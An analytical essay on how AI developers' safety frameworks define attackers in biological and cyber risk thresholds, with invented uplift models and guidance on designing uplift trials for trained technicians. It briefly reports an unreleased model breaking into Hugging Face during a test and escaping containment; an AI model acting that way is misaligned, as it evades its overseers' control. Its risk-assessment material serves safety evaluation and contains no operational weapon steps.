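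Credentials are an imperfect measure too. Microsoft defines an expert as someone with "PhD level education in related fields", which would include a new PhD in computational biology who has never grown a culture. The technician, with eight years of bench work but no doctorate, would rank lower. Aum Shinrikyo's record with anthrax suggests that for some tasks she should rank higher.

It is harder to tell whether a phrase such as "basic technical background" sets a minimum or describes a particular level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as Zhang quotes it, defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Read literally, that is a minimum, which both the technician and a professor of microbiology meet. But the word "novice" suggests a particular level, since nobody would normally call a professor a novice.

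The difference matters when a model helps some trained people but not beginners. Suppose a model's advice on laboratory work is too terse for a recent graduate to follow, but gets the technician past a problem that has held her up for months. If "basic" is a minimum, the technician fits the description and the model may have crossed the lower threshold, but if "basic" is a level, she doesn't fit and the model has not crossed it. The model has not crossed Anthropic's upper threshold either, because the technician is not a well-resourced team and may have no interest in novel weapons.

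The group of eight is further from the lower threshold. "Basic" hardly describes its two members with graduate degrees in biology, but the group has far less money than the "millions of dollars" in Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team. It also wants a known weapon, while the upper threshold covers only novel ones. If "basic" is read narrowly, a model that helped such groups but nobody less capable would cross neither threshold. OpenAI's wording leaves a similar gap between novices and experts.

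This gap may matter less than it seems, for two reasons. First, a model that greatly helps trained people may well help less trained people too, in which case it would cross the lower threshold anyway. That would have to be tested, because it doesn't follow from the definitions. Second, once a model has crossed CB-1, the safeguards Anthropic recommends apply to individuals and small teams at any skill level, so the gap affects when safeguards begin more than which attackers they should stop.

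In practice, the people who run the trials decide what "basic" means. If they recruit only participants without a biology degree, as the Amazon-led study did, they treat "basic" as excluding anyone with that degree, even if the framework's wording would include them. A reader should therefore compare the framework's definition with the recruitment rules in the developer's test reports. Where the two differ, the recruitment rules are a better guide to whose uplift the developer has measured.

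### How Anthropic's upper threshold changed

Anthropic has described the attacker in its upper weapons threshold, CB-2, in three ways since 2025.

| Version | Attacker in the upper threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | "moderately resourced state programs" |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", as an example |
| 3.3 (May 2026), unchanged in 3.4 (July 2026) | "a well-resourced team" that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist |

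The 2025 threshold covered models that could substantially improve a state program's ability to develop weapons. Its wording excluded private groups, however rich or skilled. Anthropic said at the time that it was clarifying which capabilities would require more than its existing protections.

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that extended the threshold to cover private groups. The phrase "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" comes from Zhang, who read version 3.1, but Anthropic's log describes the changes between the two versions as minor, and none concerned weapons. This description came closest of the three to the middle tier. The group of eight, with its donor, two biologists and rented laboratory, would arguably have fit it.

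Version 3.3 replaced that wording about three months later. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. A well-resourced team using such a model could do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

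Footnotes in Anthropic's policy define these terms more exactly. The team, with its millions of dollars and recent PhDs, should be one that real attackers could plausibly assemble. The small number of specialists might be in the hundreds. The comparison is with a world where the best available AI models are those of 2023. The weapons are those that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. The footnotes don't include a method for measuring substitution, but they describe the attacker much more clearly than "moderately resourced" did.

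In its update log, Anthropic says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". It gives more detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that reports the model's safety tests. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes the card, where Anthropic calls the revision a clarification of what it had always intended. Anthropic adds that its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would work equally well for the new one.

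ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes in companies' terms, mildly objects that Anthropic alone decided the change was a clarification, and says outside reviewers or regulators might disagree. It also points out that, in practice, Anthropic can apply its old arguments to the new threshold without repeating the analysis.

The objection has some force. Calling the change a "clarification" implies that the old and new thresholds are equivalent, but Anthropic's claim supports only half of that. If every argument that a model fell short of the old threshold also shows that it falls short of the new one, then the new threshold is at least as hard to cross. It could still be harder, so that some models above the old threshold would fall short of the new one. The passage that ConductAtlas quotes does not address this possibility.

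The wording gives reason to doubt it. Version 3.0 was about assisting a team, while version 3.3 is about replacing a specialist the team lacks. A model might save an expert-backed group a year of work and still be unable to replace one of the few hundred people who could lead the project. However, the change from moderate to ample resources should make the threshold easier to cross, because a richer team can do more with the same model. Which effect is larger depends on the model, but only the loss of coverage is relevant to a group with modest funds, since the policy no longer gives such a group as an example.

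The timing might also make a reader suspicious. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Three months later, it revised the threshold. A company in that position has a motive to raise the threshold, but it also has a legitimate reason to define it better, since people can easily disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold that depends on the words "moderately resourced". The public explanations are too short to show which reason mattered more.

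Crossing the upper threshold would also change Anthropic's own plans less than the description of the attacker suggests. Anthropic says it would extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share with policymakers recommendations for detecting them. The standard that well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably is again in the industry column.

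As of November 2026, Anthropic's log still listed version 3.4 as the latest version of the policy. Zhang also found the phrase about moderately resourced teams in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework of March 2026. Anthropic uses separate compliance documents to meet legal requirements such as California's, and revising its voluntary policy does not automatically revise them. Anyone concerned with Anthropic's legal duties would also need to check the wording in those documents.

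### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

OpenAI's entry in the table comes from its Preparedness Framework, which the company has said it will replace. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, saying that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to two events. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

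OpenAI appears not to have published the new framework by mid-November 2026, so the April 2025 wording is the one to judge for now. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the old framework when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the risks of training runs and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

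In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A commentator replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the document was not much of a commitment. This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to work out where moderately skilled attackers fit, because a requirement that safeguards be sufficient means little unless it specifies how often they may fail and against whom.

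OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, a month after Zhang's survey, to explain how its practices fit California law and the European Union's code of practice. At the time, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. As with Anthropic, a reader who wants to know what the company owes regulators has two documents to compare.

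OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks depends on what the model can do, not on who is using it. OpenAI describes a suitably equipped model at this level as able to find new vulnerabilities in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them "without a person guiding each step". If a model needs so little guidance, the user's skill matters less, and a threshold that omits the user seems reasonable. But a ransomware crew with experienced members could benefit a great deal from a model that still needs guidance, so for that crew OpenAI's lower cyber threshold matters more than the Critical one, which Astra crossed.

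The rewrite may not resolve any of this. After one of its most capable models escaped from a test, OpenAI made the monitoring that Constantin describes compulsory when training such models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it addresses models that act on their own. Nothing in OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite indicates that it plans to define "novice" more exactly or to add an attacker between the novice and the expert.

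## Checking whether ruling out help to novices rules out help to trained people

A developer that has tested its model only with novices may argue that the results also apply to more skilled attackers, because a model that can't help someone with simple problems is unlikely to help someone with harder ones. If this is right, separate trials with technicians are unnecessary, and the gap between a framework's lower and upper thresholds is harmless because no model could fall into it.

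### Testing the easiest cases first

Goemans and colleagues build this inference into their safety case for cyberattacks. A developer lists "risk models", each combining an attacker, a kind of attack and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then tests at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities to cause harm. If the AI cannot enable even these, they consider it unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. They expect the developer to justify its choice of risk models, and warn that secrecy about methods of attack could leave gaps in the list.

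*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about models that would be dangerous without safeguards. It argues that safeguards can keep the risk from novices low, and that the model adds no serious risk except by helping novices. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The laboratory technician has too much experience to fit that definition, so only the second claim covers her. The paper proposes to support that claim with experts' assessment of capability tests.

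Ruling out help to novices rules out substantial help to trained people only if any model that substantially helps a trained person can also help a novice. The trial with novices must also be sensitive enough to detect that help, and the testers must get as much out of the model as a trained attacker would.

These conditions are most plausible when trained people can already do everything novices struggle with and need help only with harder problems. In hacking, a novice might need the model to explain a known flaw, while an expert needs it to discover an unknown one. A model that can't explain a known flaw probably can't discover an unknown one either.

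Even then, a skilled attacker may use the same model better. Goemans and colleagues accept that light testing may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but want testers to add tools and further training for a more capable one. They add that someone with technical skills could build an agent, a program that lets a model carry out many steps by itself, which might achieve more than the attacker could by chatting with the model. The failure of novices using a chat window is therefore weak evidence about what the ransomware crew could do.

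### When a trained person lacks only one piece

The help a trained person still needs may also be easy to provide. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder, where the missing rungs matter as much as what the model can do. A technician may lack only good written advice, while a novice also lacks years of practice at the bench, which a model can't supply. A model could therefore be enough for the technician long before it could help a novice through every step.

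This objection is about which cases are easiest, and it leaves the logic of testing the easiest cases intact. Goemans and colleagues define "easiest" by the capability an attack requires. The technician needs less from the model than the novice does, so by that definition testing should start with the technician.

Gupta and colleagues accept part of this reasoning in the Amazon-led study. Except in the nuclear part, they excluded people with no relevant scientific training because they face "compounding barriers" at every stage and could not act on a model's advice. But barriers also compound for someone who has taken one college course and never worked in a laboratory. Gupta and colleagues recognise that the least skilled people are not the easiest to help, yet their upper limit on expertise excludes people who might be easier to help than the participants.

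In biology, models seem to help with some stages much more than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes their help as large and "saturated" for information, substantial for design, and low and uncertain for the full operational chain. A trained person is most likely to benefit before a novice does when help is uneven in this way.

### An invented task with five steps

Suppose a harmful task has five steps, three that need information and two that need hand skill, and an attacker must succeed at all of them. The figures here are invented. A novice has a 0.1 chance of success at every step. A technician has a 0.3 chance at each information step and 0.7 at each hand-skill step, and an expert has 0.8 and 0.9. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the product of the five chances. For the technician, that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about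 0.013.

Suppose that one AI model raises everyone's chance of success at each information step to 0.8 but doesn't change their chances at steps that require hand skill. A later model also raises any hand-skill chances below 0.8 to 0.8.

| Attacker | Without AI | AI helps with information | AI helps with information and hand skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| Technician | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
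| Expert | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With the first model, the novice's chance rises about 500-fold, but only to one in 200. The technician's chance rises 19-fold, to one in four. The novice therefore gets the largest relative uplift, but the technician gets the largest absolute uplift, at 24 percentage points compared with half a point for the novice.

The two measures disagree because hand skill affects only one of them. An attacker's chance of getting through the hand-skill steps is the same with and without the model, so it cancels out of the ratio. In the difference, it multiplies whatever the attacker gains on the information steps. That chance is 0.49 for the technician and 0.01 for the novice, so the same gain on the information steps adds 49 times as much to the technician's overall chance of success as to the novice's.

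A trial with novices could easily miss this danger. If 100 novices attempted the task with the first model, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them completed it, and a developer that had tested only novices might then conclude that the model was harmless. If 20 technicians attempted the same task with that model, about five would succeed.

A threshold also has to specify which kind of uplift it covers. In the passage Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind's framework refers to the actors who would get the "most" uplift, which would mean the novice if uplift is measured as a ratio and the technician if it is measured as a difference. Amazon's framework refers to "material uplift", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for not specifying how much uplift is material.

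Gupta and colleagues later gave a figure for material uplift. They define it as a relative increase in capability, but they test for an absolute difference, which must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. If experts rated the chance of completing the invented task from 0 to 100%, the novice's 500-fold gain would be too small to count, while the technician's gain would be more than large enough.

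The study's grading method partly solves this problem. Experts rated each stage of a plan as if every earlier stage had succeeded, so failure at one stage could not hide progress at a later one. In the example, these ratings would show the novice's jump from 0.1 to 0.8 on the information steps, which would be a warning about technicians too. However, the study reports overall uplift only if the whole plan also seems likely enough to succeed, and the novice's weak hand skill lowers that likelihood. Grading the stages separately would also miss advice that a technician could use but a novice could not.

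With the later model, the novice and the technician each have a 0.33 chance of success. Trials with novices would show a very large effect, and the inference from novices to technicians would work. But most of the technician's gain came with the earlier model, when novices still nearly always failed.

Real tasks are more complicated. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that its calculations do not yet include dependencies between steps, such as a partial failure that makes a later step harder. Retries could also matter. If the novice and the technician could each repeat a failed hand-skill step once, the technician's chance with the first model would rise from 0.25 to 0.42, and the novice's only from 0.005 to 0.018. In practice the difference might be larger, because the technician is better at noticing when a step has failed.

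The result for experts is also fragile, because they gain nothing only if the model's help is set at their own level, as it is in the example. If the model raised the chance of success at each information step to 0.95, the expert's overall chance would rise from 0.41 to 0.69. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* describes an extreme version of this problem, in which a step already marked as certain to succeed cannot show any uplift, even though AI might still let the attacker make more attempts in a year.

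How long technicians benefit more than novices depends on the field. Hacking happens entirely on computers, and CSIS notes that in the Hugging Face incident, models carried out much of an intrusion by themselves. Where a model can do the work and not just explain it, novices and trained people should become similarly dangerous sooner. Inferring that a model won't help trained people because it doesn't help novices is therefore safer for cyberattacks, for which Goemans and colleagues designed the inference, than for biological weapons, where someone still has to do the laboratory work.

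### How many people would try

Absolute uplift describes a single attempt. To estimate how many successful attacks a model would add in a year, a developer has to multiply it by the number of people at each skill level and the share of them who would try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes attempts per attacker in its estimates, along with the chance of success at each step and the damage. Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage, then subtract the risk without the model.

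The best argument for concentrating on novices is that there are so many of them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technical limits. It says many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, so the priority should be to keep future weapons from poorly resourced attackers.

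In the invented task, with the first model, novices add more successes than technicians if they make more than about 47 attempts for each one by a technician. Suppose there are 100 million novices and one million technicians, and one in ten million people at each level tries each year. Novices would make 100 attempts for each one by a technician and add about twice as many successes. If technicians were three times as likely as novices to try, technicians would add more. With the later model, which also helps with hand skill, novices would add about a hundred times as many successes as technicians if both were equally likely to try.

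The number of steps also matters. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They assume that an actor's chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve as power increases, and that there are many weak actors for every powerful one. In this model the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. The invented task behaves similarly. If it had only one information step and one hand-skill step, five attempts by novices would add as many successes as one by a technician.

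*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives estimates for real groups of people. Righetti considers attacks in which one to five people make a virus capable of causing an epidemic, and imagines an AI system that can coach people in laboratory work and help plan the attack. Each arrow in the table shows the change from having no such system to having one. The last column multiplies the other three and omits Righetti's allowance for people who are caught or stopped.

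| Group | People | Able to make the virus | Would try each year, per million | Attempts a year by people able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

PhDs individually gain the most, 20 percentage points compared with 10 for other science graduates. But there are so many more graduates that they account for most of the added attempts. Part of the graduates' increase comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would double the share who try. Without that assumption, graduates would still add nearly seven times as many capable attempts as PhDs.

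These figures support the argument from numbers, but they depend heavily on judgement. Once such AI exists, and without further safeguards, Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% to about 13%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave broadly similar estimates, with a somewhat lower median. Righetti also assumes the system can already teach laboratory skills, so it is more like the later model in the invented task than the one that only provides information.

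The middle row includes the technician, who has a biology degree, and millions of graduates who have never done bench work. An average of 1% could mean that every graduate has a small chance of being able to make the virus. It could also mean that one graduate in fifty has experience like hers, half of those could make it, and no other graduate could. So the added risk from "graduates" might come largely from technicians, and a trial that excluded them would not detect it.

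The table does not include the small funded group, because it has more than five members. Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since argued that concern about AI is "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist. They write that focusing on individuals leaves terrorist groups and states "dangerously under-examined", in a passage that almauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Righetti says that other kinds of attack need separate analysis, and that his estimate is better read as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

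Even if novices would cause most of the added harm, technicians might cause too much for a developer to ignore. In the invented population, with the first model and equal willingness to try, novices would add one successful attack about every 20 years and technicians one about every 42 years. If the developer's limit were one added attack a century, technicians alone would exceed it. Clymer and colleagues' claim that only help to novices matters would then be false. A developer could check the claim by repeating their calculation for technicians, but it would need to know how often technicians succeed with and without the model.

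## Measuring how much AI helps people who already have training

Developers test for misuse with automated tasks, expert red-teaming and controlled uplift trials. Only a controlled trial can measure how often technicians succeed with a model and without one. Participants in the largest trials have been novices. Trials with trained participants have mostly been small, and the participants have written plans rather than done laboratory work.

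### Which attacker each test stands for

In an automated test, a model answers questions or carries out tasks without a human user. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang describes, consists of 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about practical laboratory problems. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on it, according to Anthropic's April 2026 system card, while experts averaged 0.221. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also compares the model's scores with those of PhD-level experts. The experts' scores show how hard the questions are, but not how much an expert would gain from the model, because the experts answered without it. An automated test doesn't represent any particular attacker, though it comes closest to representing someone who accepts every answer and can act on it.

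The scoring can also reward details that matter more to novices than to trained users. On one of two long virology tasks, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributes such drops to shorter answers, which often skip small steps that the scoring rubric rewards. A technician could fill in many of the steps that a novice might need, so the lower-scoring model may be just as useful to her.

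In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge what the model contributes. Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 4 means it offers insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model has reached CB-1, although that threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. Experts can report how much time they saved, but they can only estimate whether a recent graduate could use the same advice.

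An uplift trial's results apply to people like its participants, working for the same length of time with the same tools. Zhang cites work on trial design by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, and warns that people often rely on a trial's results without knowing when its assumptions no longer hold.

### Why novices improved on paper but not in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off.

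Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 with internet but no AI (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner at this task. In the tasks after the first, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

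Novices did much better on written and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang from the author of the taxonomy) gave 57 novices biology questions and computer tasks. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the range they give for this figure is for an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. CSIS cites a similar result from the UK AI Security Institute, in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus.

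Differences in the tasks explain the gap between the laboratory and written-test results better than differences in the models, because both studies used leading models from the same companies at about the same time. A model can often answer a written question by itself, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone frequently outscored the novices who used them. In the laboratory, someone still has to choose the materials, handle them and notice when something has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner, but they requested the right ones about as often as participants without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

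The laboratory result also doesn't rule out that AI made a difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight harm and a substantial benefit.

None of these studies measures how much AI would help a trained person. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on participants' ability to grow cells, but nobody in the trial had much laboratory experience. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, used staff who had never worked in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of four sets of questions, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes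 per question, so the comparison doesn't show which group would gain more from AI.

### Trials with trained participants

A few trials have given AI to people with scientific training. The 2024 results below are from OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, and the 2026 results are from system cards by Anthropic.

| Participants | Date | Written task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students with some biology | 2024 | Planning a biological threat | Accuracy 0.25 points higher with AI on a 10-point scale (not statistically significant) |
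| 50 biologists with PhDs | 2024 | Planning a biological threat | Accuracy 0.88 points higher with AI on the same scale (not statistically significant) |
| 18 biologists with PhDs | April 2026 | Protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA | About 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% without |
| 10 chemists with PhDs | June 2026 | Plan involving a novel chemical agent | Ratings of uplift clustered at "moderate" |

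OpenAI's trial is the only one of these that compares two levels of training directly. The PhDs gained more than the students, which is the opposite of what you would expect if AI mainly helped beginners. But both gains were small enough to be due to chance, and the trial tested GPT-4, which is now a very old model.

The virus trial of April 2026 found a clearer effect, with Mythos Preview improving the protocols of biologists with doctorates. Twelve biologists had Mythos Preview, six had only the internet, and all had 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for ten other biologists who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The best Mythos Preview protocol still contained two, so none would have worked as written.

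When Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the protocol as an autonomous agent, its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the biologists who used the model. On this task, the biologists' training seems to have added little to what the model could write alone. That may be true of protocols in general, or it may be a weakness of the test, since much of a biologist's skill becomes useful only once lab work begins. Anthropic emphasises that a large gap would remain between a perfect protocol and a successful experiment.

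Another of Anthropic's exercises used people more like the small funded group. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of AI, planned a catastrophic attack with help from Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. The uplift ratings are the teams' own estimates, and Anthropic mentions no teams that worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much worse they would have done.

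There appears to be no published laboratory trial of AI assistance for people who already have bench experience. PhD biologists are a poor substitute for technicians, because they have learned to plan research and may have spent less time at the bench. It is not known whether a model can help someone with good bench skills but little planning experience finish work she could not otherwise finish. It is also not known how often she would finish without a model, so developers cannot calculate her uplift.

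### What training adds to a model's help

Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people might gain more than novices because an expert can ask precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and fit a good one into existing work. A novice may not know that an answer is wrong.

Some of Anthropic's red-teaming supports this. In chemistry, Mythos 5 helped users in proportion to their scientific expertise. In tests of its successor, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Scientists on Anthropic's fellowship programme also took part in red-teaming for the first time. They found that they needed their own knowledge to phrase questions that got useful information, and their plans were rated only marginally feasible.

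Other results seem to point the opposite way. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helps most with subjects the user knows little about, although one cautioned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. In June 2026, six teams used Mythos 5 to design defences against an imaginary crop disease. Three included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a biologist with a more general background. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic concluded that the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

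Six teams are too few to show this. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, and they might sometimes do so even if specialists were somewhat better. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

These findings may be explained by a model supplying specialised facts more easily than the judgement to check them. The "generalists" in these exercises had PhDs. They lacked knowledge of one plant disease, but they knew how research works and when to doubt an answer. A novice lacks both the facts and the judgement. The technician is in between. She could catch a mistake in a bench procedure but might accept a bad overall plan. If this explanation is right, a model could help her greatly with a procedure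 she half knows and mislead her about whether the project makes sense. Detecting this would require a trial that scores her bench procedures separately from her overall plan.

The red-teaming evidence is also limited. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that this conclusion depends heavily on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three rated the model's help with chemistry. Two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it helped no more than a textbook or a simple web search. With so few raters, replacing one could change the result.

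### Hacking with an autonomous agent

An automated test represents a real attacker more closely for cyberattacks, because a model can carry them out itself. The UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, according to CSIS.

An invented example shows how such progress makes the outcome depend less on the operator's skill. Suppose an AI agent completes an intrusion by itself 10% of the time. When it gets stuck, an experienced hacker can rescue the operation 50% of the time and a novice 5% of the time. The hacker then succeeds 55% of the time and the novice 14.5%. If a better agent succeeds alone 90% of the time and the rescue rates stay the same, the hacker succeeds 95% of the time and the novice 90.5%. The gap between them shrinks from about 40 percentage points to less than five.

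Other advantages may become more important as skill matters less. The ransomware crew can pay to run an agent many times, which the UK institute's earlier tests suggest would help. If an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, twenty of them would give an 88% chance of at least one success without human help. The crew also has servers, a choice of targets and a way to turn access into money, and a test of one agent on one target doesn't measure any of these advantages.

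Scores for autonomous agents are good evidence that novices will soon be able to do more, but incomplete evidence about skilled groups, because an agent's failure at a task doesn't show whether a practitioner could have helped it succeed. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. A developer could start by giving the same agent to novices and experienced hackers, then recording how often the agent gets stuck, how often each group gets it going again, and how much each group spends.

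### Designing a trial for technicians

Suppose a developer wants to know whether AI helps technicians complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of a dangerous one. The number of people it needs depends on how often they succeed without AI, p₁, and with it, p₂. A standard approximation for the number in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 assumes the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm when AI has no effect and 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. The success rates below are invented.

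| Success without AI | Success with AI | Technicians needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 30% | 45% | 160 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 |
| 80% | 90% | 197 |

If AI raised success from 30% to 45%, a trial with 20 technicians in each group would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the increase. Every group in Anthropic's virus trial had fewer than 20 people. That trial could still detect an effect because the effect was large and because it scored protocols on a 96-point scale, which carries more information than success or failure. By a similar approximation, groups of 12 and 6 can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for most research on people.

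**Recruitment.** The average result for a mixed group can understate an effect that is large for some of its members. Suppose AI raises technicians' success rate from 30% to 60% but leaves recent graduates' at 30%. If half the participants are graduates, the average with AI is 45%, and the trial needs 160 people in each group instead of the 40 it would need with technicians alone. A short practical test before the trial would distinguish the two kinds of people better than job titles, which are unreliable. The developer could then divide people of each skill level evenly between the groups.

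Dropouts similarly increase the number of participants a trial needs. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 of the 153 participants left early or attended too few sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. If one technician in six dropped out and was counted the same way, success rates of 30% and 45% would fall to 25% and 37.5%, and the number needed in each group would rise from 160 to 212.

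A comparison group with good resources makes an effect smaller and harder to detect. Suppose technicians succeed 30% of the time with the tools of 2023, 45% with last year's AI and 60% with the new model. If the comparison group is limited to the tools of 2023, the expected gain is 30 points and the trial needs 40 people in each group. If the comparison group has last year's AI, the expected gain is 15 points and the trial needs about 170 in each. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant in a virology task the key research paper, and those with AI scored 0.534 while those without it scored 0.582. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task, but the researchers think the paper was probably the main reason AI didn't help.

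A trial can miss the benefit of AI if it is too short or too long. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had up to 156 hours each, while a technician working full-time for a year would have about 2,000. If a trial is too short, almost everyone fails, as happened there. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a trial is long enough for nearly everyone to finish, success rates can't differ much either, even if AI cuts the work from ten months to four. Recording when each person succeeds would capture the time saved.

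To measure what a model can do, participants need a version without safeguards. Participants in a 2024 RAND study used public versions and ran into refusals, so the study's finding that AI made little difference may reflect the safeguards as much as the models' abilities. Participants also need to know how to use the model. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. If half the technicians used a model badly and gained nothing from it, the measured effect would halve. Pairing each technician with an experienced user, as Anthropic did in some exercises, would reduce this problem, but the trial would then represent a small team rather than one person.

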